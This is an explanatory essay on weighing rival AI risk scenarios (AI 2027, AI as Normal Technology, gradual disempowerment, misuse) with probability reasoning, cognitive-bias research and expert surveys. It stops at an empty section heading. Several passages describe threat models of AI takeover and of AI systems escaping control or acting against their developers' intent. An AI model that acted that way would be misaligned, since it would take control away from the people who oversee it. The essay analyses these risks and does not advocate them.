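# How to judge which AI risk scenario is more likely when evidence is thin

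## Which scenarios compete, and why is the evidence thin?

Researchers have described several scenarios for how artificial intelligence (AI) might develop and how it might go badly wrong. In one, AI systems surpass human ability within a few years. In another, AI spreads through the economy over decades, roughly as electricity did. Each scenario is a set of possible futures that share a broad course of events. It matters which scenario is more likely because precautions that suit one may be useless or harmful under another. Governments and companies have to choose their precautions before anyone knows how things will turn out, and they have very little evidence to guide them.

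### Four accounts of what could happen

The best-known account of rapid change is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group. The scenario depends on a feedback loop in which AI systems good enough to speed up AI research help produce better systems, which speed it up further. *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author's post on Astral Codex Ten, outlines the timeline. AI agents, which carry out tasks of many steps on their own, gradually improve through 2025 and 2026. In 2027, coding agents greatly speed up AI research, AI passes the human level around the middle of the year, and by early 2028 it reaches superintelligence, an ability far beyond that of people. Meanwhile, the US government forms close ties with the AI companies, China steals the leading American system, and an arms race begins. *AI 2027* has two endings, one with a slowdown and one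 in which the race continues, and presents the whole scenario as one possible future out of many.

The main opposing account, *AI as Normal Technology*, came out in the same month. It is an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. Someone invents a method, a company turns it into a product, people decide to use it, and then organisations, laws and habits change around it. They argue that each of these steps limits how fast AI can change society. Electric dynamos hardly showed up in productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, because the gains came only when factory owners rebuilt their factories around production lines. Self-driving cars took over two decades to reach the road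 because they have to learn where mistakes hurt people, while AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an outside comparison of the two accounts, says they differ on whether progress depends on lessons from use. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence emerges in relative isolation inside a laboratory, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think progress has to wait for those lessons. The harms they expect are mostly familiar ones, such as inequality, job losses in particular occupations and mass surveillance.

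*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe in which no AI system makes a coordinated attempt to seize power. The paper argues that economies and states serve people tolerably well largely because they need people. Payments for labour have stayed near 60 percent of US output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent of output. If AI could do most work better and more cheaply, firms that insisted on close human oversight would lose out to firms that didn't. Money would stop flowing mainly to workers, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to care what its citizens want. People couldn't easily use the state to protect their place in the economy, because the companies that gain from automation would also gain the means to influence politics and culture. Eventually people would permanently lose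 the ability to command resources or affect outcomes, which the paper counts as an existential catastrophe.

In the remaining scenario, someone deliberately uses AI to mount a large cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and the AI does what its user wants. Such misuse is hard to prevent partly because a harmful project can consist of harmless pieces. Narayanan and Kapoor use the example of phishing, in which an attacker tricks an employee by email. The attacker needs to scan public profiles, pick a target and write a persuasive message, and a model that writes the message has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud. They conclude that defences belong at later stages of an attack, in email filters or controls on dangerous biological materials. They also think that AI tends to help defenders more than attackers, at least in cybersecurity. Much of the disagreement about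 how bad misuse could get is about whether AI does favour defenders.

More than one of these scenarios could happen. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* disagree mainly about how fast change will come. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes one way people might lose control. Misuse is a different route to disaster, and the world could suffer both. Severity is a separate question, since a cyberattack can be anything from a nuisance to a calamity. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) separates such questions by describing each risk along several dimensions, including whether anyone intends the harm and whether one AI system or many cause it. On these dimensions, gradual loss of control is unintended and caused by many systems, while misuse is intended by definition.

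The speed of AI progress also doesn't determine the route a scenario takes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual accounts, observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI; the gradual part is the loss of human power. Scenarios with a fast start can also end very differently. The AI Futures Project has run a role-playing exercise more than 30 times, starting from April 2027 in its own story. It reports on its *About Us* page that the AI follows human intentions in some runs but not in others, that every run includes cyberattacks, and that a few escalate to a world war.

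Some of the accounts do exclude each other. In September 2025, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that people who look for a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027* risk an inconsistent mixture, because the two views assume different things about how technology changes society. Their view also conflicts, less obviously, with that of Kulveit and colleagues, although both expect slow change. Narayanan and Kapoor expect supervising AI to make up a growing share of human work, and they expect market pressure to sustain this because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. Kulveit and colleagues expect close supervision to be a competitive disadvantage, so the two groups could agree on the pace of change and still disagree about whether people will be needed.

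### How likely, and which is likelier

How likely a scenario is and whether it is likelier than a rival are separate questions that are easy to confuse. Suppose a woman gives gradual diffusion a probability of 60 percent and rapid acceleration 20 percent, leaving 20 percent for futures that fit neither. Probability here measures her confidence, from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). Odds divide one probability by another, so hers are 0.60 / 0.20 = 3, or 3 to 1 in favour of gradual diffusion. Her brother thinks both accounts are probably wrong and gives them 6 percent and 2 percent, so his odds are also 3 to 1. They agree on how much likelier gradual diffusion is than rapid acceleration, even though her probability for each scenario is ten times his.

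A low probability for one scenario is therefore no argument for its rival. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said in a 2026 podcast interview (AXRP, episode *50*) that the team had forced itself to name the exact goals its fictional AI systems would have, and that it gave the chosen goals a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent. He said any single detail will be unlikely. The improbability of those details is no reason to favor *AI as Normal Technology*, whose details would also be improbable if Narayanan and Kapoor had supplied them.

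Odds need more care when both scenarios can come true. If someone gives gradual disempowerment a 30 percent probability and a misuse catastrophe 10 percent, the odds are 3 to 1, but she can't use them to decide which scenario to expect instead of the other, because both may happen. New evidence can also raise both probabilities at once.

A person's starting odds are the odds she gives one scenario over another before taking an observation into account. To update them, she multiplies by the likelihood ratio, the probability of the observation under one scenario divided by its probability under the other. Suppose a new AI system passes a very difficult exam, and supporters of both scenarios had given this an 80 percent chance. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.8, or 1, so odds of 3 to 1 stay at 3 to 1. The result may be remarkable, but it doesn't help her choose between the scenarios.

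### Why so little evidence bears on the choice

The evidence is thin largely because the outcomes in question have never happened. An insurer can price car accidents because it has records of many of them. Such a set of similar past events is called a reference class, and Narayanan and Kapoor write that for AI risk there is "no useful reference class nor precise models". They still draw on history, reasonably, when they predict slow diffusion, since electricity, computers and the internet all took decades to spread. But these cases are evidence only if AI resembles those technologies in the relevant way, which *AI 2027* doubts. History offers even less evidence about disempowerment, because no known society has been able to do without people. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even societies that did abhorrent things to their own members depended on people, which left people some influence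 and eventually brought the system down if it failed to meet basic human needs.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question without anyone having to see a similar asteroid strike first. Narayanan and Kapoor use this example to explain what they call a speculative risk, one whose true size might be zero and which research might resolve. They put catastrophic misalignment (an AI system that acts against the intent of its developer or user, with disastrous results) in that class. The comparison somewhat overstates how well AI research can settle such questions. The astronomers had an accepted theory of orbits, so they knew which measurements to make and what each result would mean. No one has an equivalent theory for predicting how much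 faster AI research will go once AI does most of it. *AI 2027* predicts an explosion of ability, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect bottlenecks outside the laboratory that no improvement in a system's design can remove. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland describe much of their own work as guesswork.

Engineers have estimated the chance of disasters that lack a long record. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 broke a nuclear accident down into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined the results. This method works when engineers can list the ways a machine might fail. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that AI fits this condition poorly, because general-purpose systems work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, they found that research on AI catastrophes remains mostly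 qualitative, with few methods for giving scenarios probabilities or comparing them systematically.

The next few years may not decide the matter, because the two sides seem to have no strong disagreements about them. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group, hosted a two-day workshop. Kapoor, the researcher Nicholas Carlini and Thomas Larsen, another *AI 2027* author, attended. They looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. Carlini then brought the two sets of authors together to write down what they agreed on, and Asterisk published their joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in November 2025.

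The statement centers on what they call strong AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning systems that learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as the best humans. They all agree that AI will behave as a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, because whenever AI automates one part of a process, another part becomes the bottleneck. They thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would match or beat human experts on every capability test in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, the leading models of the time. They also wrote that none of them would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, only barely agreed. Their median forecasts, the years by which each saw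 an even chance of strong AGI, were then 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland. When *AI 2027* came out, their medians had been 2028, 2031 and 2031.

Both scenarios are consistent with a run of excellent test scores and with a run of bad failures, and the two sides disagree about how much the scores mean. Narayanan and Kapoor think the tests measure practical ability badly, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. *AI 2027* accepts that there is a gap between scores and usefulness but treats it as smaller, and it uses certain tests of research skill as important evidence of how close AI research is to being automated. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that if developers build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, their view has failed or is no longer useful. That would settle much of the disagreement, but too late for anyone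 to prepare.

The overlap may be smaller than it looks, because "possible" and "not that surprised" are vague. Two people can both call an event possible while one gives it a probability of 80 percent and the other 30. Asking participants for numbers might have revealed differences that the workshop missed. The statement also covers only two of the scenarios, but the same problem appears in *Gradual Disempowerment*, where people can lose economic influence for years while output grows and living standards hold up, so the early stages look like ordinary prosperity.

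The sides disagree even about how to interpret facts about the present. One survey found that 40 percent of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, which sounds like very rapid adoption. But most of them used it seldom, and Narayanan and Kapoor stress that this use amounted to between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours. They complain in their newsletter that each side seems to grow more certain of its own interpretation as more adoption data come in.

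The woman with odds of 3 to 1 faced ordinary uncertainty, since she had a list of possibilities and a number for each. Under deep uncertainty, people cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the list of possible outcomes. Jackson and colleagues find something close to this in research on AI catastrophe, where experts disagree about both the structure of the scenarios and the values to put into them. Narayanan and Kapoor say that personal estimates of the risk often differ by orders of magnitude. The joint statement ends by calling for measurements that could distinguish its two futures before either arrives, and reports joint work on some of them.

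## How must scenarios be stated before they can be compared?

*AI 2027* tells a story dated by month, with a theft and an arms race. *AI as Normal Technology* mostly describes a mechanism and a pace. A reader may find *AI 2027* more convincing simply because it is easier to picture, although each event it adds makes the whole story less probable. To compare the two fairly, the reader first has to restate them so that neither gains from how it is told.

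### Why detail convinces

The claim that AI research speeds up sharply in 2027 and China also steals the leading American system can't be more probable than the claim that AI research speeds up sharply in 2027, because every future that fits the longer claim also fits the shorter one. Under the conjunction rule, the probability that A and B both happen is never higher than the probability of A, even if A makes B very likely.

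The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that people readily break the rule that adding a detail cannot make a description more probable. They described a woman called Linda, who was 31, single and outspoken, had studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 undergraduates whether Linda was more probably a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Of these, 85 percent chose the feminist bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman think people answer by judging how well a description matches Linda. Mentioning feminism improves the match even though fewer women fit the description.

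Even experts can mistakenly judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. When Tversky and Kahneman gave hospital physicians short cases and asked them to rank symptoms by probability, an average of 91 percent ranked the combination of a rare symptom and a typical one above the rare symptom alone.

Tversky and Kahneman's experiments on forecasting come closest to the problem with AI scenarios. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average was 0.14 percent. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations, and their average was 0.47 percent. Adding a cause more than tripled the estimate, even though the two events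 together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone. Students made the same error when they estimated the chance of a deadly flood in North America at 2.2 percent, but at 3.1 percent if the question specified that an earthquake in California caused it.

Tversky and Kahneman concluded that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but can badly mislead anyone who uses them as the main way to judge probability. They added that relying on scenarios biases people toward outcomes that follow from a chain of likely steps, over equally probable outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways. Scenarios may therefore make rapid AI acceleration seem more likely than slow spread, because acceleration is easy to describe as a chain of steps, while slow spread could result from any of many ordinary obstacles that make weak stories.

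Critics have questioned how much these experiments prove. *Analyizing the Conjunction Fallacy as a Fact* (2024) describes the hypothesis that people take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman had tested this by changing the wording to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". The error rate was still 57 percent, so misreading probably explains only part of the effect. The Istanbul result has a different weakness, which is that no forecaster saw both questions. Nobody contradicted himself, and the longer question may have reminded its readers of a danger that the others had overlooked. But the estimates still depended on what the question mentioned, and estimates of AI scenarios could do the same.

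Gigerenzer (1991), also a psychologist, objects more fundamentally that most of these supposed errors don't violate probability theory. He draws on the view that probabilities are frequencies, so the theory doesn't apply to a single case such as Linda's job. AI scenarios are single cases too, so if he is right, there is no correct probability for people to get wrong. The conjunction rule still holds, though, at least as a rule for betting. A bet on a story with an added detail can lose when a bet on the story without it would have won, and the reverse never happens.

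People are more consistent when they estimate counts instead of percentages. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 percent of students gave a higher figure for the combination. When they asked how many men out of 100, the error rate fell to 25 percent, and it fell to 11 percent among students who also first estimated how many of the men were over 55. A forecaster can likewise ask herself how many of 100 possible futures contain rapid acceleration, and how many of those also contain a theft by China. She can't count the futures, but she will notice if her second number is larger than her first. Paying people helps less reliably. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) reports a lower error rate in one experiment that paid people, and another in which neither payment nor feedback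 helped unless the researchers simplified the problem.

### The likeliest story and the likeliest kind of future

Suppose a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening given the steps before it. The chance that every step so far has happened is 80 percent after one step, 64 after two, 51 after three, 41 after four and 33 after all five, so someone could think each step is likely and still expect the scenario not to happen.

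A five-step scenario might still be the best single guess. If each step has an 80 percent chance of happening, regardless of the others, the chance that all five happen is about 33 percent. The chance that only the third fails is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 8 percent. But any of the five steps could be the one that fails, so the chance that exactly one fails is about 41 percent. The full scenario is therefore more likely than any other single story, but it is less likely than the five stories with one failure combined.

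*AI 2027* describes strong AGI arriving in 2027. The joint statement in Asterisk calls this scenario plausible but faster than the team's median expectations. A scenario can be set in the most likely year and still be earlier than the median. Suppose a forecaster gives strong AGI a 15 percent chance of arriving in 2027 and a 5 percent chance of arriving in each later year until the total reaches 100. Her most likely year is 2027, but she doesn't reach an even chance until the end of 2034. Showing that 2027 is too early would refute one scenario but do little to weaken the broader claim that AI will accelerate rapidly once it automates AI research. Likewise, a supporter can't defend the broader claim by showing that the details of one scenario fit together well.

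### Scenarios that exclude one another and that someone can check

Gradual disempowerment and a misuse catastrophe, which had probabilities of 30 and 10 percent in the earlier example, can both happen. One way to separate them is to list four futures: disempowerment alone, misuse alone, both, and neither. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 0.3 × 0.1, or 3 percent, which leaves 27 percent for disempowerment alone and 7 percent for misuse alone. Disempowerment alone is then nearly four times as likely as misuse alone. These figures change if a misuse catastrophe would make people hand more power to AI, so the forecaster has to say how the scenarios are connected.

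*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* overlap because Narayanan and Kapoor don't deny that strong AGI could exist. In the joint statement, they say it might be reached gradually, in which case their framework might remain useful, but they consider that endpoint too far off to foresee. Asking "Will strong AGI arrive?" therefore doesn't separate the two accounts, but asking "Will it arrive by the end of 2035?" comes much closer. A single cutoff date, however, puts arrivals in December 2035 and January 2036 in different scenarios, although the worlds would be nearly the same. Asking about several dates reduces the problem.

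A date doesn't help if the two sides would disagree about whether the event had happened. The statement defines strong AGI by comparison with top humans, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider it a joint property of a system and its environment. If a company announced a system that could do everything top humans can, but had only shown this in its own laboratory, *AI 2027* might count it as strong AGI while Narayanan and Kapoor waited to see it work outside. The statement's example of booking a flight to Paris is better. It compares the AI with a human travel agent, who may choose an inconvenient departure time but won't send the customer to London by mistake. Anyone could check that claim in 2029 if it specified a website, a number of attempts and an allowed error rate. The two sides also agree that AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet, but they admit that this is hard to make precise.

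In a usable set of scenarios, rapid acceleration might mean that by the end of 2035 companies are using AI systems that can replace top experts in nearly all work done at a computer, as judged by a panel both sides accepted beforehand. Gradual diffusion could mean that no such systems are in use by then, although working hours spent with AI have grown in most years. Anything else, such as a treaty or a war that stops AI development, goes into a catch-all for the possibility that none of the listed scenarios is right. People will disagree about these definitions, but it is better to argue about them now than in 2035, when each side will know which definition favours it.

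### Equal detail on both sides

The Linda problem shows what happens when detail narrows an event. Detail can also raise the judged probability of an event without narrowing it at all. "Death from an accident" and "death from a car crash, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" describe the same event, yet people tend to give the longer description a higher probability. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, account for this by attaching judged probabilities to descriptions of events, where other theories attach them to the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, written s, which is roughly how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability of A as against B is

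P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Unpacking a description, or breaking it into parts, usually brings more evidence to mind and raises its support. Suppose a man's support for "AI causes a catastrophe" is 2 and his support for "it doesn't" is 8. He will put the probability of a catastrophe at 2 / 10, or 20 percent. A friend then lists misuse, loss of control and gradual disempowerment. The man's support for a catastrophe doubles to 4, and his estimate rises to 4 / 12, or 33 percent. If the friend had instead listed good defences, slow progress and effective regulation, the man's support for "it doesn't" might have doubled to 16, and his estimate would have fallen to 2 / 18, or 11 percent.

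He isn't necessarily making a mistake in either case, since the list may remind him of real possibilities. The problem is that his friend unpacked only one side. If she had doubled the support for both, his answer would have been 4 / 20, which is still 20 percent. To give both sides equal detail, a forecaster should look as hard for a route to slow progress as for each route to rapid acceleration, and describe both at the same level. The length of the documents matters little.

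The psychologist Philip Tetlock found a related effect in political experts. In experiments reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he asked them to work through possible futures for countries such as Canada, where Quebec might secede. As they considered more scenarios in more detail, each one seemed more likely to them, and their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures added up to more than one. The effect was stronger in the experts he called foxes, who draw on many ideas, than in hedgehogs, who hold to one big theory. Being open-minded may be a disadvantage here, because open-minded people can find something plausible in every scenario.

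Some work does need detail. In 2024 the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb in Atlanta, and it specified the street corner, the radioactive material and the wind direction. Insurers need such facts to estimate claims, even if no one thinks this exact bomb is likely. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) suggests something similar for AI, with one group writing catastrophes in rich causal detail and independent underwriters estimating their probability and cost. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) also separates the tasks, using scenario analysis to identify risks and other techniques to judge how likely they are. This separation stops writers from judging the likelihood of their own scenarios. It helps the underwriters less, because they still have to read the details, and Tversky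 and Kahneman's forecasters misjudged the invasion of Poland scenario after only reading it.

### The scenario nobody has thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford has given perhaps the best argument for including a catch-all. Scientists often settle on a theory by ruling out its rivals, which works only if they have thought of the right one. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Stanford argues from the history of science, especially theories of heredity, that they have repeatedly failed to think of it. Darwin, Galton and Weismann each missed serious alternatives that fitted the evidence of their day, including some that later scientists accepted. Stanford infers that today's scientists are probably missing alternatives to some of their theories too. People who write AI scenarios have less evidence than Darwin had, so it would be surprising if their lists were complete.

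Carpenter and colleagues account for the same worry in their model of AI risk by dividing possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. Writing new scenarios moves catastrophes out of the unimagined group, but we cannot count how many remain in it.

Stanford's argument applies in full to a list of ways AI might cause a catastrophe, because the list may omit causes no one has thought of. It applies less to some broad scenarios, which are much harder to miss. For example, either companies are using strong AGI by the end of 2035 or they aren't, and those two options cover every possible future. The catch-all therefore matters more for a list of routes to disaster than for a list of dates.

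It is also hard to see how evidence could bear on a catch-all, because a forecaster can't say how probable any observation would be under "something else." She doesn't need that probability to compare the scenarios she has named. The brother in the earlier example could update his odds of 3 to 1 without considering the 92 percent he left for other futures. But he would need to consider that 92 percent before recommending a policy, since a plan that suits both named scenarios could fail in most of the futures he expects.

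Support theory suggests that people will give the catch-all too little probability, because "something else" names no specific possibilities and so brings almost nothing to mind. A forecaster can correct for this a little by asking how often earlier lists of dangers left out what later happened. When someone proposes a new scenario, its probability should come mostly from the catch-all, unless the scenario also gives the forecaster reason to doubt those already listed.

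### What surveys of experts can show

If experts give each scenario a separate probability, the total may exceed 100 percent, as it did in Tetlock's experiments. Researchers can prevent this by making them divide 100 percent among the scenarios, but then the answers depend on how the list is divided, which psychologists call partition dependence. People tend to start with an equal share for every option and adjust too little. Someone who has no idea how an AI catastrophe would happen might give misuse, loss of control and "other" a third each. If the questionnaire splits misuse into cyberattacks, biological weapons and autonomous weapons, the same person might give each of the five options 20 percent, which raises the total for misuse from 33 to 60 percent.

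A 2021 survey by Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett illustrates the difficulty of comparing scenarios. They contacted 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning either human extinction or the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and to estimate the probability of each scenario on that assumption. Besides an "other" option, there were five scenarios: a superintelligent system that takes over, many AI systems that gradually gain influence and then escape control, a world that pursues easily measured goals at the expense of what people value, a war that AI makes worse, and deliberate misuse. Respondents disagreed considerably about which scenario was most likely, most were very unsure of their own estimates, and no scenario was rated clearly more likely than the rest.

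Near-equal averages like these could mean that the risks are about equally likely. They could also come from ignorance, or from the format, since an even split over six options gives each about 17 percent whatever the options are. Averages can also be nearly equal when few respondents gave near-equal answers. If half the respondents put nearly all their probability on superintelligence and the other half put it on war, the two averages would match even though no respondent thought the two equally likely. Given how much the respondents disagreed and how unsure they were, the survey is poor evidence that the scenarios are equally likely. A later survey could test the format's effect by giving a random half of its respondents a list that merges war and misuse into one option. Respondents who know something about the risks should give the merged option about as much probability as those with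 the full list give war and misuse combined. Respondents who are just spreading their probability evenly would give it about a fifth.

In a more recent and much larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study covered 24 risks, and experts rated only those they knew about. For each risk, they distributed 100 points over five levels of harm in the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

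The experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm if organisations and governments take no further precautions aimed at AI. Dangerous capabilities (such as deception or weapons design) had the highest estimate, at 21.5 percent, and AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks were at 21.0 percent. With pragmatic precautions, both estimates fell to 12 percent, but none of the 24 fell below 5 percent.

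These figures don't give odds between rival scenarios. Eighteen risks at 10 percent or more add up to at least 180 percent, which is possible only because several can happen together or one disaster can count under several headings. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon would plausibly belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and warn against using the individual figures to calculate the chance of at least one catastrophe.

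The experts didn't divide 100 percent among the 24 risks, so the near-ties in this study can't come from that. They did divide it among five levels of harm for each risk, and an expert who spread her points evenly would give catastrophe 20 percent, close to what the panel gave the two highest risks. But her average severity would be 3 on the scale from 1 to 5, and the five highest risks scored between 3.44 and 3.49, so the panel was doing more than spreading points evenly. The drop from 21.5 to 12 percent also shows that the experts responded to the content of the question. The 5 percent floor is harder to interpret. Some of it could come from experts who consider catastrophe nearly impossible but still put a few points there because it is one of the five options.

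The order of the risks is also uncertain. Only 0.05 points separate the first from the fifth, and different experts often rated different risks. When all 272 experts were asked to pick the three risks that concerned them most, overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came eighth, but it came twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues say that small changes to the wording of the levels could move a risk across the 10 percent line. They note that forecasting tournaments, some of which set the threshold for catastrophe at 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030. Some of the gap between those estimates and the experts' must come from the definition, but measuring how much would require asking both groups the same question.

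## Where can starting odds come from?

The woman with odds of 3 to 1 in favour of gradual diffusion might have got them by looking at how earlier technologies spread, by breaking a scenario into steps and multiplying their probabilities, or by running a computer model. People have tried all three methods on AI, and their answers vary enormously, mostly because of choices they made before they calculated anything.

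### Past cases

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody can justify a number for the chance that AI causes human extinction. A forecaster can defend her number by pointing to past cases, deducing it from a theory, or appealing to her own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think her judgement is only a guess if she has neither cases nor a theory.

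Past cases are a good guide when the same kind of process produces the new event, as with coin tosses. For car accidents, an insurer's estimate might change by 20 percent depending on which drivers it counts as similar, which insurers can tolerate. Political events are harder. No country had left the euro by 2015, but Tetlock pointed out that a forecaster could treat a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction from AI resembles past events far less than a Greek exit did. People have compared it with the extinction of animals, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. We can't learn from these comparisons whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it, and the forecast depends on both.

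Astronomers can do better with asteroids because they have a theory of how an impact's energy relates to its frequency. They can use it to estimate how often large impacts happen from the thousands of small ones they have observed.

The same method is less reliable for terrorism, where there is no physics to support it. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, uses a list of over 13,000 attacks from a 50-year period. The death tolls follow a regular curve, and extending it to the whole human race gives a chance of about 3 in a billion that a terrorist attack causes extinction in the next 50 years. Titotal advises readers not to take this estimate seriously. The data cover three orders of magnitude and the extension covers another seven, so a slight downward bend in the curve would make the estimate at least a thousand times smaller. For AI,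 there are far fewer deaths to work from, and they involve today's systems rather than the ones people worry about.

The choice of past cases can decide which scenario looks more likely. Someone who compares AI with electricity and the internet will expect it to spread over decades, because they did. Someone who compares it with the arrival of a more intelligent species will expect people to lose out, because many animals did when humans arrived. Both comparisons have some basis, since AI is a product that customers have to learn to use, and it may also come to plan and compete better than people do. Both are also imperfect, because electricity never did research and no animal species built, tested and sold its own rival. The species comparison doesn't supply a frequency either. Humans wiped out some animals, bred others and hardly affected many more, and the forecaster would have to decide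 which of these count.

She could use both comparisons, weighting each by how apt she finds it. Suppose she thinks a technology like electricity would have a 2 percent chance of replacing top experts within ten years, and a new intelligent competitor a 50 percent chance. If she gives the first comparison a weight of 80 percent and the second 20 percent, her estimate is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 12 percent. With weights of 60 and 40 percent, it is about 21 percent. Nearly all of the estimate comes from the second comparison, so it depends mostly on the weight she gives that comparison, which she can't look up.

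Forecasters who defend such estimates reply that other dangers also lack a useful record. Nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, yet governments still have to judge whether a particular move makes their use more likely. Someone who refuses to give a number and calls the risk "negligible" is still making an estimate, but a vaguer one.

Putting numbers on their views also lets people find mistakes in them. Suppose a man puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million. He thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a cyberattack using AI will shut down the US power grid for a day, and says that if this happened, he would raise his estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand. The futures that include the attack contribute 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times his total. At least one of his three numbers has to change, and he wouldn't have noticed the inconsistency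 if he had just called the risk negligible.

These replies show that stating a probability is useful, but they don't show that the probability is accurate, so much of the original objection remains. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of extinction as an academic activity and object to governments relying on them. But they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which is itself a claim about likelihood with no better record of past cases to support it. They answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That may be right politically, but it doesn't make either scenario more likely.

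Ignorance doesn't justify a moderate probability either. In an example from titotal, a man who knows nothing about volcanoes is asked how likely a giant eruption at Yellowstone is in the next 50 years. He says 5 percent, because anything lower would feel overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his answer is about 700 times too high.

### Counting the years

Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability for something that has never happened, using only the length of time it has failed to happen. The rule assumes that success has the same chance every year, that nobody knows this chance, and that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. Averaged over all those values, the probability of n years without success is 1/(n+1), and the probability of n+m years without success is 1/(n+m+1). Dividing the second by the first gives the probability that failure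 continues for m more years after n have passed. What remains is the chance of success within those m years:

P = m / (n + m + 1).

The forecaster could count from 1956, when the Dartmouth workshop gave AI its name. That gives 70 years without strong AGI by 2026, and the chance of it in the next ten is 10/81, or about 12 percent (odds of about 1 to 7). She could also count from 2012, when a neural network won an important image-recognition contest by a wide margin and the present wave of research took off. That gives only 14 years, and the chance rises to 10/25, or 40 percent (odds of 2 to 3). Both starting years are defensible, and the rule doesn't specify which to use.

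The rule also has an absurd consequence. With n at 0 and m at 1 it gives one half, so the researchers at Dartmouth should have expected an even chance of success within a year. Tom Davidson dealt with this in a 2021 report on what he called semi-informative priors, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He replaced the one half with a first-year chance, f, based on how often people have achieved other ambitious research goals. The formula becomes

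P = m / (n + m + 1/f − 1),

which is Laplace's rule again if f is one half. Davidson favoured a value of around 1/300. The chance for the ten years after 2026 is then 2.6 percent counting from 1956 and 3.1 percent counting from 2012, so the starting year hardly matters any more. But f now matters a great deal. With 1/100 and a start in 1956 the answer is 5.6 percent, and with 1/1000 it is 0.9. Davidson also tried counting researchers' effort and computing power in place of calendar years, which raises the probability when either grows fast. His central estimate, all considered, was about 8 percent by 2036.

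Davidson's version is better than Laplace's because the forecaster can argue about f by looking at other technologies. Neither version uses evidence about what AI can now do, because the forecaster adds that evidence afterwards through likelihood ratios. She could easily use it twice by accident. If she starts her count in 2012 because progress since then has been so impressive, that progress has already raised her odds, and she shouldn't raise them again for the same progress.

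### Chains of steps

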